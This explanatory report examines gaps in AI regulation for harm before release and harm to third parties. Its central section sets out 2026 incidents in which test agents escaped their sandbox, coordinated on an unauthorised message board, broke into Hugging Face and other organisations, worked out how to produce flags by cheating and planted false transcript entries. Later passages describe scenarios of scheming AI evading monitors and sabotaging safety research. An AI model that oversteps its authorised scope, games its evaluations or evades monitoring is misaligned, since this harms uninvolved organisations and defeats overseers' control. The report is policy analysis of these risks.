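# Harm before release and harm to third parties: what rules on AI model behaviour miss, and which laws could reach it

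## What rules on model behaviour cover, and the two kinds of harm outside them

A general-purpose AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to write text, make images, produce software or carry out tasks on a computer. Companies and legislatures have written many rules on how these models should behave towards their users, such as what a chatbot must disclose, which requests it must refuse and which images it may not make. Two kinds of harm fall largely outside those rules. A model can do damage before release, while its maker is building it, testing it or using it in-house. It can also hurt people who never used it, whether or not it has been released. Lawmakers have other ways to address these harms, including duties that start before release, compulsory incident reports, powers to halt work, lawsuits and insurance, but people disagree about how well each would work.

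### From training to release

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models; statutes usually identify them by computing power, revenue or spending. Their work on a model begins with training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model predicts text well. Later rounds of training reward the model for good answers or finished tasks, and during these rounds it may already run code or operate other software. During evaluation, staff or outside testers give the model tasks to find out what it can do and whether any of its abilities are dangerous. Internal use means that employees use the model for the company's own work, such as writing code or running experiments. Release means making the model available to anyone outside the company, through an app, through a programming interface (API) that other businesses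 pay to connect to, or as a download. Many statutes call release "deployment" or "placing on the market", and their definitions vary.

In practice the stages overlap. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model can go from experiment to daily use without any moment that clearly counts as deployment, and that a model that speeds up work on its successor is both a research project and a working tool. The in-house version may also differ from the public one. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters. Employees sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may give them access to the company's code or let them start training runs. Such a version stays unreleased even after the restricted one is on sale.

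*The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of 1,725 risks, sorts them by whether they occur before or after deployment, and puts risks that span both or have no clear time in a separate class. Internal use could fall on either side of that line, depending on whether it counts as deployment. Release is an easier line to apply, because it depends on whether anyone outside the company can use the model.

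### Three kinds of product-behaviour rule

A product-behaviour rule is a rule about what a released model may say or do, whether written by a legislature or by the developer. Developers' own specifications are the most detailed kind. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the intended behaviour of the models behind ChatGPT and the company's other products, and ranks the instructions they receive. A small set of "root" rules, mostly prohibitions, applies whatever anyone asks. OpenAI's system-level instructions rank next, followed by those of businesses that build on the API, those of the end user, and finally defaults that context alone can override. The model may not help a user make a bomb, because a prohibition applies, but it will write a comic insult on request, because the user's instruction outranks the default against abuse.

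The rules do consider third parties, since one of the three goals OpenAI states at the outset is to prevent serious harm to "users or others". In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that the Spec covers the model but leaves out much of the surrounding product, that a separate framework deals with dangerous capabilities, and that the text usually aims up to three months ahead of how the models actually behave. The Spec sets a public target and does not promise to compensate anyone.

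Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a similar document, which it calls a constitution. It wrote the constitution for its "mainline, general-access" models and notes that some specialised models do not fully fit. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write it, spoke for himself in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026 and said that such a document would ideally cover every model whose behaviour people might care about, including models in internal use, research models and helpful-only models.

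Consumer and chatbot law is the second kind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which hold lasting, humanlike conversations with their users. An operator must disclose that the companion is artificial if a user could otherwise be misled, must keep a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, and must remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The statute defines an operator as someone who makes such a platform "available to a user in the state", and it excludes bots used only for internal research. Any person who suffers injury in fact from a violation, not only a user, may sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A parent might therefore have a claim, but only if the operator breached a duty that concerned its dealings with a user.

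States other than California also took up chatbot legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) reports that 2025 was the first year in which several US states introduced or enacted bills aimed explicitly at chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the European Union have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The same rules require labels on deepfakes, and these labels help people who only see the image.

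Bans on particular outputs do more to protect third parties. The EU has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a provider may not put such a system on the market unless it has adequate technical safeguards. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban applies from 2 December 2026, also covers putting a system into service and using it, and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. It adds that individuals may complain to the authorities or go to court. The person in the picture has usually never used the system that made it, so a product-behaviour rule can protect third parties when its drafters intend it to, though this one covers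 only a narrow class of images.

### Why the rules start with a customer

Rules on AI model behaviour follow the pattern of ordinary product safety. Manufacturers crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards and run trials of medical devices before sale, mainly to protect the consumer. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the research organisation METR in January 2025, grants that this pattern suits AI if most of the danger comes from malicious customers or mass adoption. Kwon and Casper trace the gaps in current AI statutes to three assumptions inherited from product safety: that development ends before use begins, that risk comes from use outside the company, and that duties begin when a product enters the market. Unlike a car, which normally stays on the track during testing, a model may have an internet connection while it is being tested.

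Customers can also protect themselves to some degree by complaining, posting what happened, or taking their money elsewhere. OpenAI openly relies on this when it gives businesses on its API broad latitude, trusting that those that restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. Kwon and Casper add that users, outside researchers, journalists and competitors expose problems with released systems, and that companies often respond with real improvements. Problems with internal use come to light only if the company or an insider chooses to disclose them.

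A third party is a person or organisation that is neither the developer nor a user of the model that harms it, so it cannot respond by cancelling a subscription. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, meaning damage from an economic activity that falls on people outside the transaction. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) gives the example of a firm that makes and sells aluminium. Pollution from the plant harms other people, and neither the seller nor the buyer has a reason to take that harm into account. Rules against externalities therefore generally have to be mandatory, because the contracting parties would set aside a default rule that protects someone outside the contract.

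Much of OpenAI's Spec consists of defaults that customers can override, which is sensible where the customer bears the consequences. But when a default protects third parties, the customers who can override it have the least reason to keep it. OpenAI's most serious prohibitions avoid this problem because they are set at root level, which customers cannot override.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the same economics to AI companies. A company has less reason to spend money preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed, hard to trace or borne by outsiders, and it may lose customers to a less careful rival if it delays a release for more testing. Harm is even harder to trace when models act as well as answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that places a harmful order with a supplier. The supplier's web page, the search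 step that let the page in, the model that followed it, the authority to order and the review cycle that let the order repeat all contributed. No liability rule can put the cost on the right party without a record of those steps.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) collects publicly reported incidents with generative AI and finds that most of them harmed people or organisations that had not interacted with the system. Its examples include the unknowing subject of a deepfake and a magazine that was not told that submissions it received were machine-written. The collection is decent evidence that third parties get hurt, but it can show very little about how often harm comes before release, because accidents inside a company often do not become public.

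### Two gaps, and where they meet

Sorting harm by when it happens and whom it hits gives four cases.

| | Harm to a user | Harm to a third party |
|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | An in-house coding assistant wipes out an employee's week of experiments. | A model under test breaks into another company's server. |
| **After release** | A companion chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself. | A customer makes a sexual image of a classmate with an image generator. |

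More product-behaviour rules cover the teenager than any of the others. They cover the classmate where a legislature has banned that particular output. Almost none of them cover the employee, but she can hold her employer to account, and the employer knows which model caused the harm. The company with the broken server has no relationship with the developer.

Closing one gap would leave the other open. If California applied its chatbot duties from the first day of testing, an employee who tried out the companion would gain protection, but the owner of the server would not, since the duties would still concern conversations with users. If the EU widened its ban to every sort of harm to outsiders but applied it only to systems on the market, the classmate would be better off, but the owner of the server would still be unprotected, because nobody had put the model on the market. Both gaps apply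 in the server owner's case, which is no longer hypothetical, because models under test broke into other organisations in 2026.

### Five questions to ask of any rule

Whether a rule reaches a given harm depends on five separate things.

1. Has the duty begun at this stage of the model's life? The event that starts a duty is its trigger, and it may be release, internal use, a training run or a level of spending.
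2. Does the duty cover what caused the harm? A rule about answers may not extend to actions, or to a mistake in setting up a test.
3. Does it protect this person and this kind of loss?
4. Is the harm large enough? Many laws have a harm threshold, a size or kind of harm below which the duty does not apply.
5. Would anyone able to act find out?

In an invented case, a developer is testing an unreleased model on a routine maintenance task, freeing up disk space, and someone has left the test machine connected to the internet. The model reaches a badly protected server belonging to an architect in another country, treats it as part of the exercise, and deletes her drawings. The rule in force requires a released chatbot to refuse to help with hacking.

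The rule does not apply, because its duty begins at release and the model is unreleased. A legislature might amend the rule to start the duty before release, but the rule would still not address the cause of the harm. It governs how a chatbot answers a request for help, and here nobody asked for help with hacking. A differently worded rule could do better. For example, OpenAI's Spec includes guidance on side effects that favours reversible actions, which would at least apply to the deletion.

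The rule covers the victim and the type of loss fairly well. Refusing to help hackers is meant to protect the people they would attack, and destroyed files are a typical result of an attack. The rule also sets no minimum loss, so it covers small losses too. Whether the architect could recover any money is less certain, because a duty to refuse does not by itself give the victim a claim.

The main practical difficulty is discovering the harm. The architect sees an empty folder and may blame a criminal or a failed disk. The developer could find the cause in its logs, but only if someone reads them. A regulator has no user complaint to start from. Amending the trigger would therefore bring her closer to a remedy only if the rule also covered the model's own actions and required someone to look for the damage and report it.

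### The case for rules that start at release

There are good arguments for the present arrangement, and some of its critics acknowledge them. METR agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as criminals abusing a model for cyberattacks or the wide spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and considers such testing probably necessary. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, which argues for much earlier intervention, calls such testing "necessary but not sufficient". OpenAI says its systems interact with hundreds of millions of users, so catching a flaw before release prevents all of those users from exploiting it to harm others. On this view, a rule aimed at the product also protects third parties, and does so just before many more people are exposed.

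Rules that apply before release also have drawbacks. Kwon and Casper, who want more oversight of internal use, warn that badly drafted rules could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. Unrestricted models are valuable in research, and researchers could lose access to them if a rule treated every in-house copy like a public product. Regulators who inspect a laboratory would also see trade secrets, which could leak to competitors. Kwon and Casper think confidentiality rules can manage this risk, as they do in other high-stakes industries, but acknowledge that they are complex to set up.

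The disagreement is largely about how much harm a model can do before anyone outside the company can use it. For a model that only answers questions from a handful of employees, the defenders are probably right that release is the moment that matters. Their case is weaker when an unreleased model can run programs and reach the internet, because longer testing also gives it more time in which it could damage someone else's property. The Centre for Future Generations notes that a model a company judges too dangerous to sell still exists on the company's computers, where someone may steal it. METR proposes that developers keep the tests and also check for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, monitor what models do inside the company, secure the weights, and tell the public how they handle unreleased models.

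## The 2026 incidents in which models under test broke into other organisations

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for developers to share. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The Hugging Face case is the best documented because the company, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers have each published a long account.

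### The test and the models

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit a security flaw in software. Each task went to an agent, a copy of a model that uses a computer to work through a job on its own. The agent had to break into a practice target inside an isolated test environment and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

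Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that roughly 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to see the most they could do. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more often they tried something outside the rules.

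An internal research model caused most of the damage. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI put on sale that month, and was trained to persist with long tasks and work alongside other agents. Only a few staff used it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described it as a "pre-release model", which implied that OpenAI planned to release it. A week later the company clarified that the model was a prototype it had never meant to release. The difference could matter in law, because a duty that applies to preparing a product for the market might cover a pre-release model but not a prototype the company never planned to sell.

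Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, set up differently from the ones customers use, also took part. METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved to the research model and about 5% to Sol, and says neither was a helpful-only model.

OpenAI had nevertheless reduced the safeguards on both. It switched off the filters that block customers' hacking requests, because they would have prevented it from measuring what the models could do. It also left out the standing instructions used in its products and the second model that reviews risky actions. After the incident, OpenAI reran the test with its commercial set-up and found that attempts to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is an early result from OpenAI itself, and the company deliberately avoids that set-up when it measures maximum ability. In such tests, the isolation of the test environment is almost the only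 protection for outsiders. OpenAI had meant the environment to keep the agents off the internet, but they found weaknesses in the software around it and got out.

### What Hugging Face and others lost

OpenAI reports that its agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They obtained credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. They also copied private data, including a 731 MB file from a user's account, and put some of what they took in public datasets on Hugging Face's site. Some of the loss therefore fell on Hugging Face's users, who were further removed from OpenAI than Hugging Face itself.

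Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the attacker had tampered with the public models and datasets. The company rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and advised users to replace their access keys as a precaution. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's later technical account, pointed out that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The harm was mostly lost confidentiality and staff time. Laws that count deaths or large property losses may not cover such harm, and whether California's SB 53 covered it depends partly on a threshold of this kind.

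The attack on Hugging Face had other victims too. The agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. The agents also stored material in an account on another service, which OpenAI has not named. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI counted four accounts on four services and said the agents had only read two of the accounts. It also mentioned a few more that its models had accessed in other evaluations.

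### Warning signs, attack and disclosure

The first signs appeared in May, two months before the attack, when OpenAI's models used strangers' accounts while still in development. That month, agents in training runs also began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service, although OpenAI meant them to work alone. On 13 May one of them used a Hugging Face user's login, which was already exposed online, to look for a missing file. On 26 May agents in another research workload used more such logins to set up a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July break-in.

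An internal team saw some of the messages, and some forbidden internet access, in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages, and advised that the run did not need to stop. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next security incident in July were not aware of the message board or its significance.

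On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the shared service and it failed. The next day, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service, told the software's maker about the flaw, and restarted its security tests on 7 July. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and on 11 July they ran their first commands on a Hugging Face server. The break-in lasted until 13 July.

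Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Its security system uses language models to separate real threats from routine alerts. The company made the intrusion public on 16 July and informed law enforcement. It said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but that it did not know which model was involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data.

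Two days later an alert in OpenAI's systems led its staff to the agents, which had by then also broken into part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its investigators had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them in response to the attack, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

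Nine days passed between the first commands on Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's warning, even though OpenAI held the agents' records throughout. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though METR's investigation did not cover that claim. OpenAI paused some of its model work afterwards.

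Published start dates for the attack vary because the companies count from different events. OpenAI dates the agents' return to the internet to 8 July and the break-in to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, runs from 9 to 13 July and covers about 17,600 actions. It includes a first stage in which the agents passed through other parties' systems before reaching Hugging Face.

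Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios reports that by late August Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents.

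### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to examine how the agents behaved. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never posted on the board. But more than 90% of the agents using the board at the height of the attack took part in the attack. Some handed out assignments, and others risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the rest. Together they reached results that METR thinks none could have reached alone. A safety test that scores one agent at a time would probably underestimate what the same model can do in a group.

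The accounts differ on why the agents chose Hugging Face. OpenAI first said the agents wanted solutions to the test. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. It also found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved any score. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face has also softened its early wording about answer keys. OpenAI still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver.

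Whatever the motive, the agents had no instruction to attack an outside company. METR reports that their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw in the practice target. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact wording of those instructions. Several agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face lay outside the task. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and set the point aside because it still needed a solution. At least one other declined to take part. A reader quotes that passage under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the METR report on the forum LessWrong.

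OpenAI and METR agreed in advance on seven questions, all about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. Nearly all the records METR saw dated from 7 July or later. METR did not examine the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, how good OpenAI's safeguards were, how much Hugging Face lost or whether the repairs were adequate. It could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself, and it could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away.

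METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read them. The researchers caught Sol making errors and say they cannot rule out that it misled them. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had planted, although all the ones METR found were small, obvious experiments.

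OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published text. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credit. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls in drafting.

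Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's openness with transcripts and staff set an excellent precedent. The LessWrong reader disagreed, and objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. The METR report is strong evidence about what the agents did, but it provides much less evidence about whether OpenAI took reasonable care, which is what a court or a regulator would most want to know.

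### Anthropic, Meta, Google and the Medicare portal

Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its evaluation runs and found that its models had breached three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic announced the three breaches on 30 July and disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

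A developer that tests on this scale can harm outsiders even if almost every run goes well. The models broke into three organisations, a small number for so many runs. These breaches came to light because Anthropic reviewed its own records.

The Meta and Google cases also arose in testing, and both involved Irregular, a contractor that tests the security of AI models. According to Dubach, OpenAI has had incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and describes them as separate from the Hugging Face attack. Outside testers complicate any legal duty, because a rule that binds only the developer may miss the firm that set up the test and holds the records, while a rule that binds only whoever runs the test gives the developer less reason to check how careful its contractor is.

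In another case, involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, months passed before anyone told the Australian government. Hugging Face's security team caught the intruder within days and could start repairs before it knew who was responsible. A victim that has not noticed the intrusion cannot start repairs or warn the people whose records it holds.

### Refusal rules and the companies' own specifications

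A rule that released chatbots must refuse to help with hacking would have protected neither Hugging Face nor the architect, because it applies only after release and covers only requests for help. OpenAI never released the research model. It did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, but customers could not use the version under test, so a court would have to decide whether releasing one version brings the test copies under the rule.

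OpenAI's staff made the only request in this case, a legitimate one to break into a practice target. OpenAI says its customer filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work itself. Requiring those filters during testing might therefore have prevented the real break-in, but only by blocking the test, so OpenAI would have known less about the models' abilities before selling them.

When Hugging Face, the victim, gave the attack records to commercial models for analysis, the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. The company stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

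The companies' own specifications address the problem more directly. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to stay within the scope of autonomy agreed for a task and to limit side effects, and breaking into an uninvolved company violates both instructions. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should keep to what it has been asked and authorised to do. It also says it is better for Claude to report that a task cannot be done than to get around a safeguard to finish it. That advice applies directly to an agent given an impossible hacking task.

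However, both documents are aimed mainly at models that customers use, so it is unclear whether they apply to a research prototype. OpenAI's training also in effect rewarded conduct that its published rules prohibit. OpenAI found that some agents had exploited flaws in their training environment to complete a task and been rewarded for it, and that this kind of behaviour became more common over one of the runs that produced the research model. Hugging Face cannot enforce those rules in any case, and would have to rely on ordinary liability law for any compensation.

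The table compares the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

| Stage | Whose model was running | Who was harmed | Kind of loss | Who noticed | Delay before the victim was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and other research, May 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face users with exposed logins | Unauthorised use of their accounts | OpenAI | OpenAI published an account about three months later |
| Testing, July 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face and some of its users | Private code, credentials and data; cost of repairs | Hugging Face | Nine days from the first commands on its servers; it had already found the intrusion itself |
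| Testing, July 2026 | OpenAI | Holders of four accounts on other services, including a Modal customer | Unauthorised access; use of two accounts to support the attack | Investigators at OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI was still notifying service owners on 28 July, over two weeks after the attack |
| Testing, from April 2026 | Anthropic | Three organisations | Unauthorised access to their systems | Anthropic, in its review of past runs | Public disclosure came on 30 July, more than three months after the earliest tests may have taken place |

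## Harm from building and internally using a model

The break-ins of 2026 happened because models under test reached somebody else's computers. A developer can also harm outsiders without a model breaking into anything. A thief may copy an unreleased model, or the company's own staff may misuse it. To train models, companies copy books and personal data from people who never agreed, and they build data centres whose power sometimes comes from gas turbines near people's homes. The evidence of harm is much stronger for copying books and running gas turbines than for model theft and internal use.

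### Theft of a model's weights

A model's weights are computer files, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot close an account or read the logs. The filters that block customers' dangerous requests usually run as separate software, so the thief does not get them. The model may still refuse some requests because its developer trained it to, but the thief can retrain it until it complies, and a helpful-only version would comply without retraining.

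If someone steals a model's weights, the people most at risk are those the thief then targets, for example with a cyberattack. Testing the model before release does little to protect them. METR adds that training is harder to undo than release or internal use. A company can withdraw a model from customers or tell staff to stop using it, but the weights remain worth stealing. Keeping the model secret helps a little, because thieves are less likely to go after a model they have not heard of, but it also keeps the public from knowing about the risk.

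METR argues its case without citing any theft of a frontier model. The theft of private code from Hugging Face is indirect evidence at best, because a frontier model's weights are far larger than code and harder to move unnoticed.

Developers have their own reasons to guard model weights, which are expensive to produce. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) reports that 20 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to invest in protecting unreleased weights from outsiders and disloyal staff. But much of the damage from stolen weights is an externality, because it falls on the thief's later victims.

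### Internal use of unreleased models

In January 2025 METR argued that a company can endanger the public by using a powerful model internally. An employee might use the model for private or ideological ends, and METR doubts that society wants a few people to decide in secret how to use such systems. An AI agent might also pursue a goal that nobody gave it. For example, it might sabotage research, copy its own weights off the company's computers, or persuade or threaten people into helping it. METR thinks some of this could begin during training.

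METR also objects to the secrecy itself. People can be more suspicious of photographs if they know that a model can produce a convincing one of any scene. If the developer keeps that ability secret, anyone who misuses the model can fool the public more easily.

Three months later Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published the report by Stix and colleagues. It gives detailed scenarios of how people could lose control of AI systems and how a small group could gain too much power. Both dangers involve future models more capable than any on sale at the time.

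In the loss-of-control scenario, a company uses its best model to design and train the next one. The new model is better at this work and takes it over, and the cycle repeats. With each round, the staff have less time to check the new model before it starts work, and they understand less about how it was made.

Stix and colleagues illustrate the speed with a rough calculation. They start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a developer needs only a third of the computing power to reach the same performance a year later. They then suppose that AI researchers raise the yearly gain from three times to nine times. At that rate, the company's algorithms would become three times as efficient in six months instead of a year, because 9^0.5 = 3.

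They call this tripling the rate of progress, but going from a yearly factor of three to a factor of nine only doubles the speed. Tripling it would mean a yearly factor of 27, so a year's progress would take four months. Either way, the calculation assumes that a model can speed up research this much and keep doing so, which is the most disputed point.

Fast research becomes dangerous in this scenario if the model doing it has the wrong goals and conceals them, which researchers call scheming. Stix and colleagues imagine a system whose task is to improve AI research. It cuts the cost of training to a third, which impresses the developers, so they give it more computing power and freedom. Ethics reviews and legal questions then slow it down. When it quietly gets around one of these obstacles, it finishes more work, which makes it more likely to evade others. Eventually it hides copies of itself,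 tampers with the monitoring software and sabotages safety research that might expose it. By the time anyone notices, millions of copies could be working across the company and its partners.

In the power scenario, the danger comes from the people directing the model, which may do exactly what they tell it to. An executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of a model far ahead of its rivals. A traditional coup needs many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan, but here the model does much of the planning and persuasion. Outsiders might not notice the advance in the model's abilities, because it could come from better software without the new hardware that usually makes such progress visible. Stix and colleagues also describe a slower route, in which governments come to depend on a company's AI for strategic work and power shifts to the company without anyone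 planning it.

They mention a small real example of insiders steering a model. In early 2025, Grok 3, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to reports that an xAI engineer seemed to confirm. Outsiders had a chance to notice because Grok 3 was public, but they would have had little chance if only employees had used it.

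Both scenarios are still forecasts, but companies already report heavy use of models in their research. When Stix and colleagues wrote, Google was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Progress was slower than he predicted, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026.

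In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it should be treated with caution. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI claimed to have an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days while people set the priorities. These announcements weaken one part of the power scenario, since the companies are publicising a trend that Apollo feared they would hide. But the companies choose what to publish, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

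Some of the misbehaviour in the loss-of-control scenario has occurred on a small scale. OpenAI's training runs had rewarded agents for exploiting flaws to finish a task, much as the imagined system learns to work around its reviewers. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, OpenAI disclosed a separate incident on 20 July 2026, the day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. It had paused another model, which it had been using internally, after the model got around internal controls and, in one case, disguised its actions from a monitor. The incident supports METR's view that monitoring should begin before release, but it falls far short of a hidden plan to take over a company.

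### Copying books and personal data

Training a language model takes an enormous amount of text, and most of the people who wrote it never agreed to that use. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which had obtained books from pirate websites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. But he also found that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books to a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training.

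A trial over damages was due that December, and The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reports that damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) reports that authors and publishers receive about $3,000 a book and had claimed 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered. The books covered are about 7% of the number in the library. Some authors thought the sum too small, and others opted out and are still suing.

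The unlawful act was acquiring and keeping the copies, so the authors did not have to show that Claude had repeated their words to a customer, or even that Anthropic had released it. On Alsup's reasoning, a company that obtains its books lawfully may train on them without asking, so the case does not help an author who objects to the training itself. The settlement also sets no precedent, and dozens of similar cases are still in the courts.

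Training text also contains names, addresses, opinions and other personal details. The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation, applies when a company collects and stores such information, so it can cover a training set long before the company has a model to sell. A company may not need consent if it has another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. The harm is harder to prove than the copying of a book. Few people learn that a developer has copied their old forum posts, and a loss of privacy has no market price from which to calculate damages.

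### Air pollution and power demand in Memphis

Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, runs a data centre called Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Its power comes from gas turbines mounted on trailers about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. In August 2025 a consultant for the company told the state regulator that it planned to have 16 turbines, according to a letter to Musk from the Democratic congressman Frank Pallone (2026). A year later there were 69. People living nearby breathe the pollution whether or not they use Grok, but nobody can say how much of it comes from development, because the data centre supports the Grok models both before and after release.

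Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which harm health directly and help form smog and fine particles. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, compared satellite readings from April to July 2025, before the turbines arrived, with the same months of 2026. Average nitrogen dioxide in the air within 10 km rose by 50%. They estimate that the turbines emitted about 870 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour after February 2026, roughly 19 times what they would expect under the state's permit for 41 permanent turbines, which the company has not finished installing.

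In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise close to the site. It was the most unusual increase since 2020 at any of the 656 US urban locations they compared. The increase spread downwind and grew as turbines arrived, and two nearby power plants emitted far too little to explain it.

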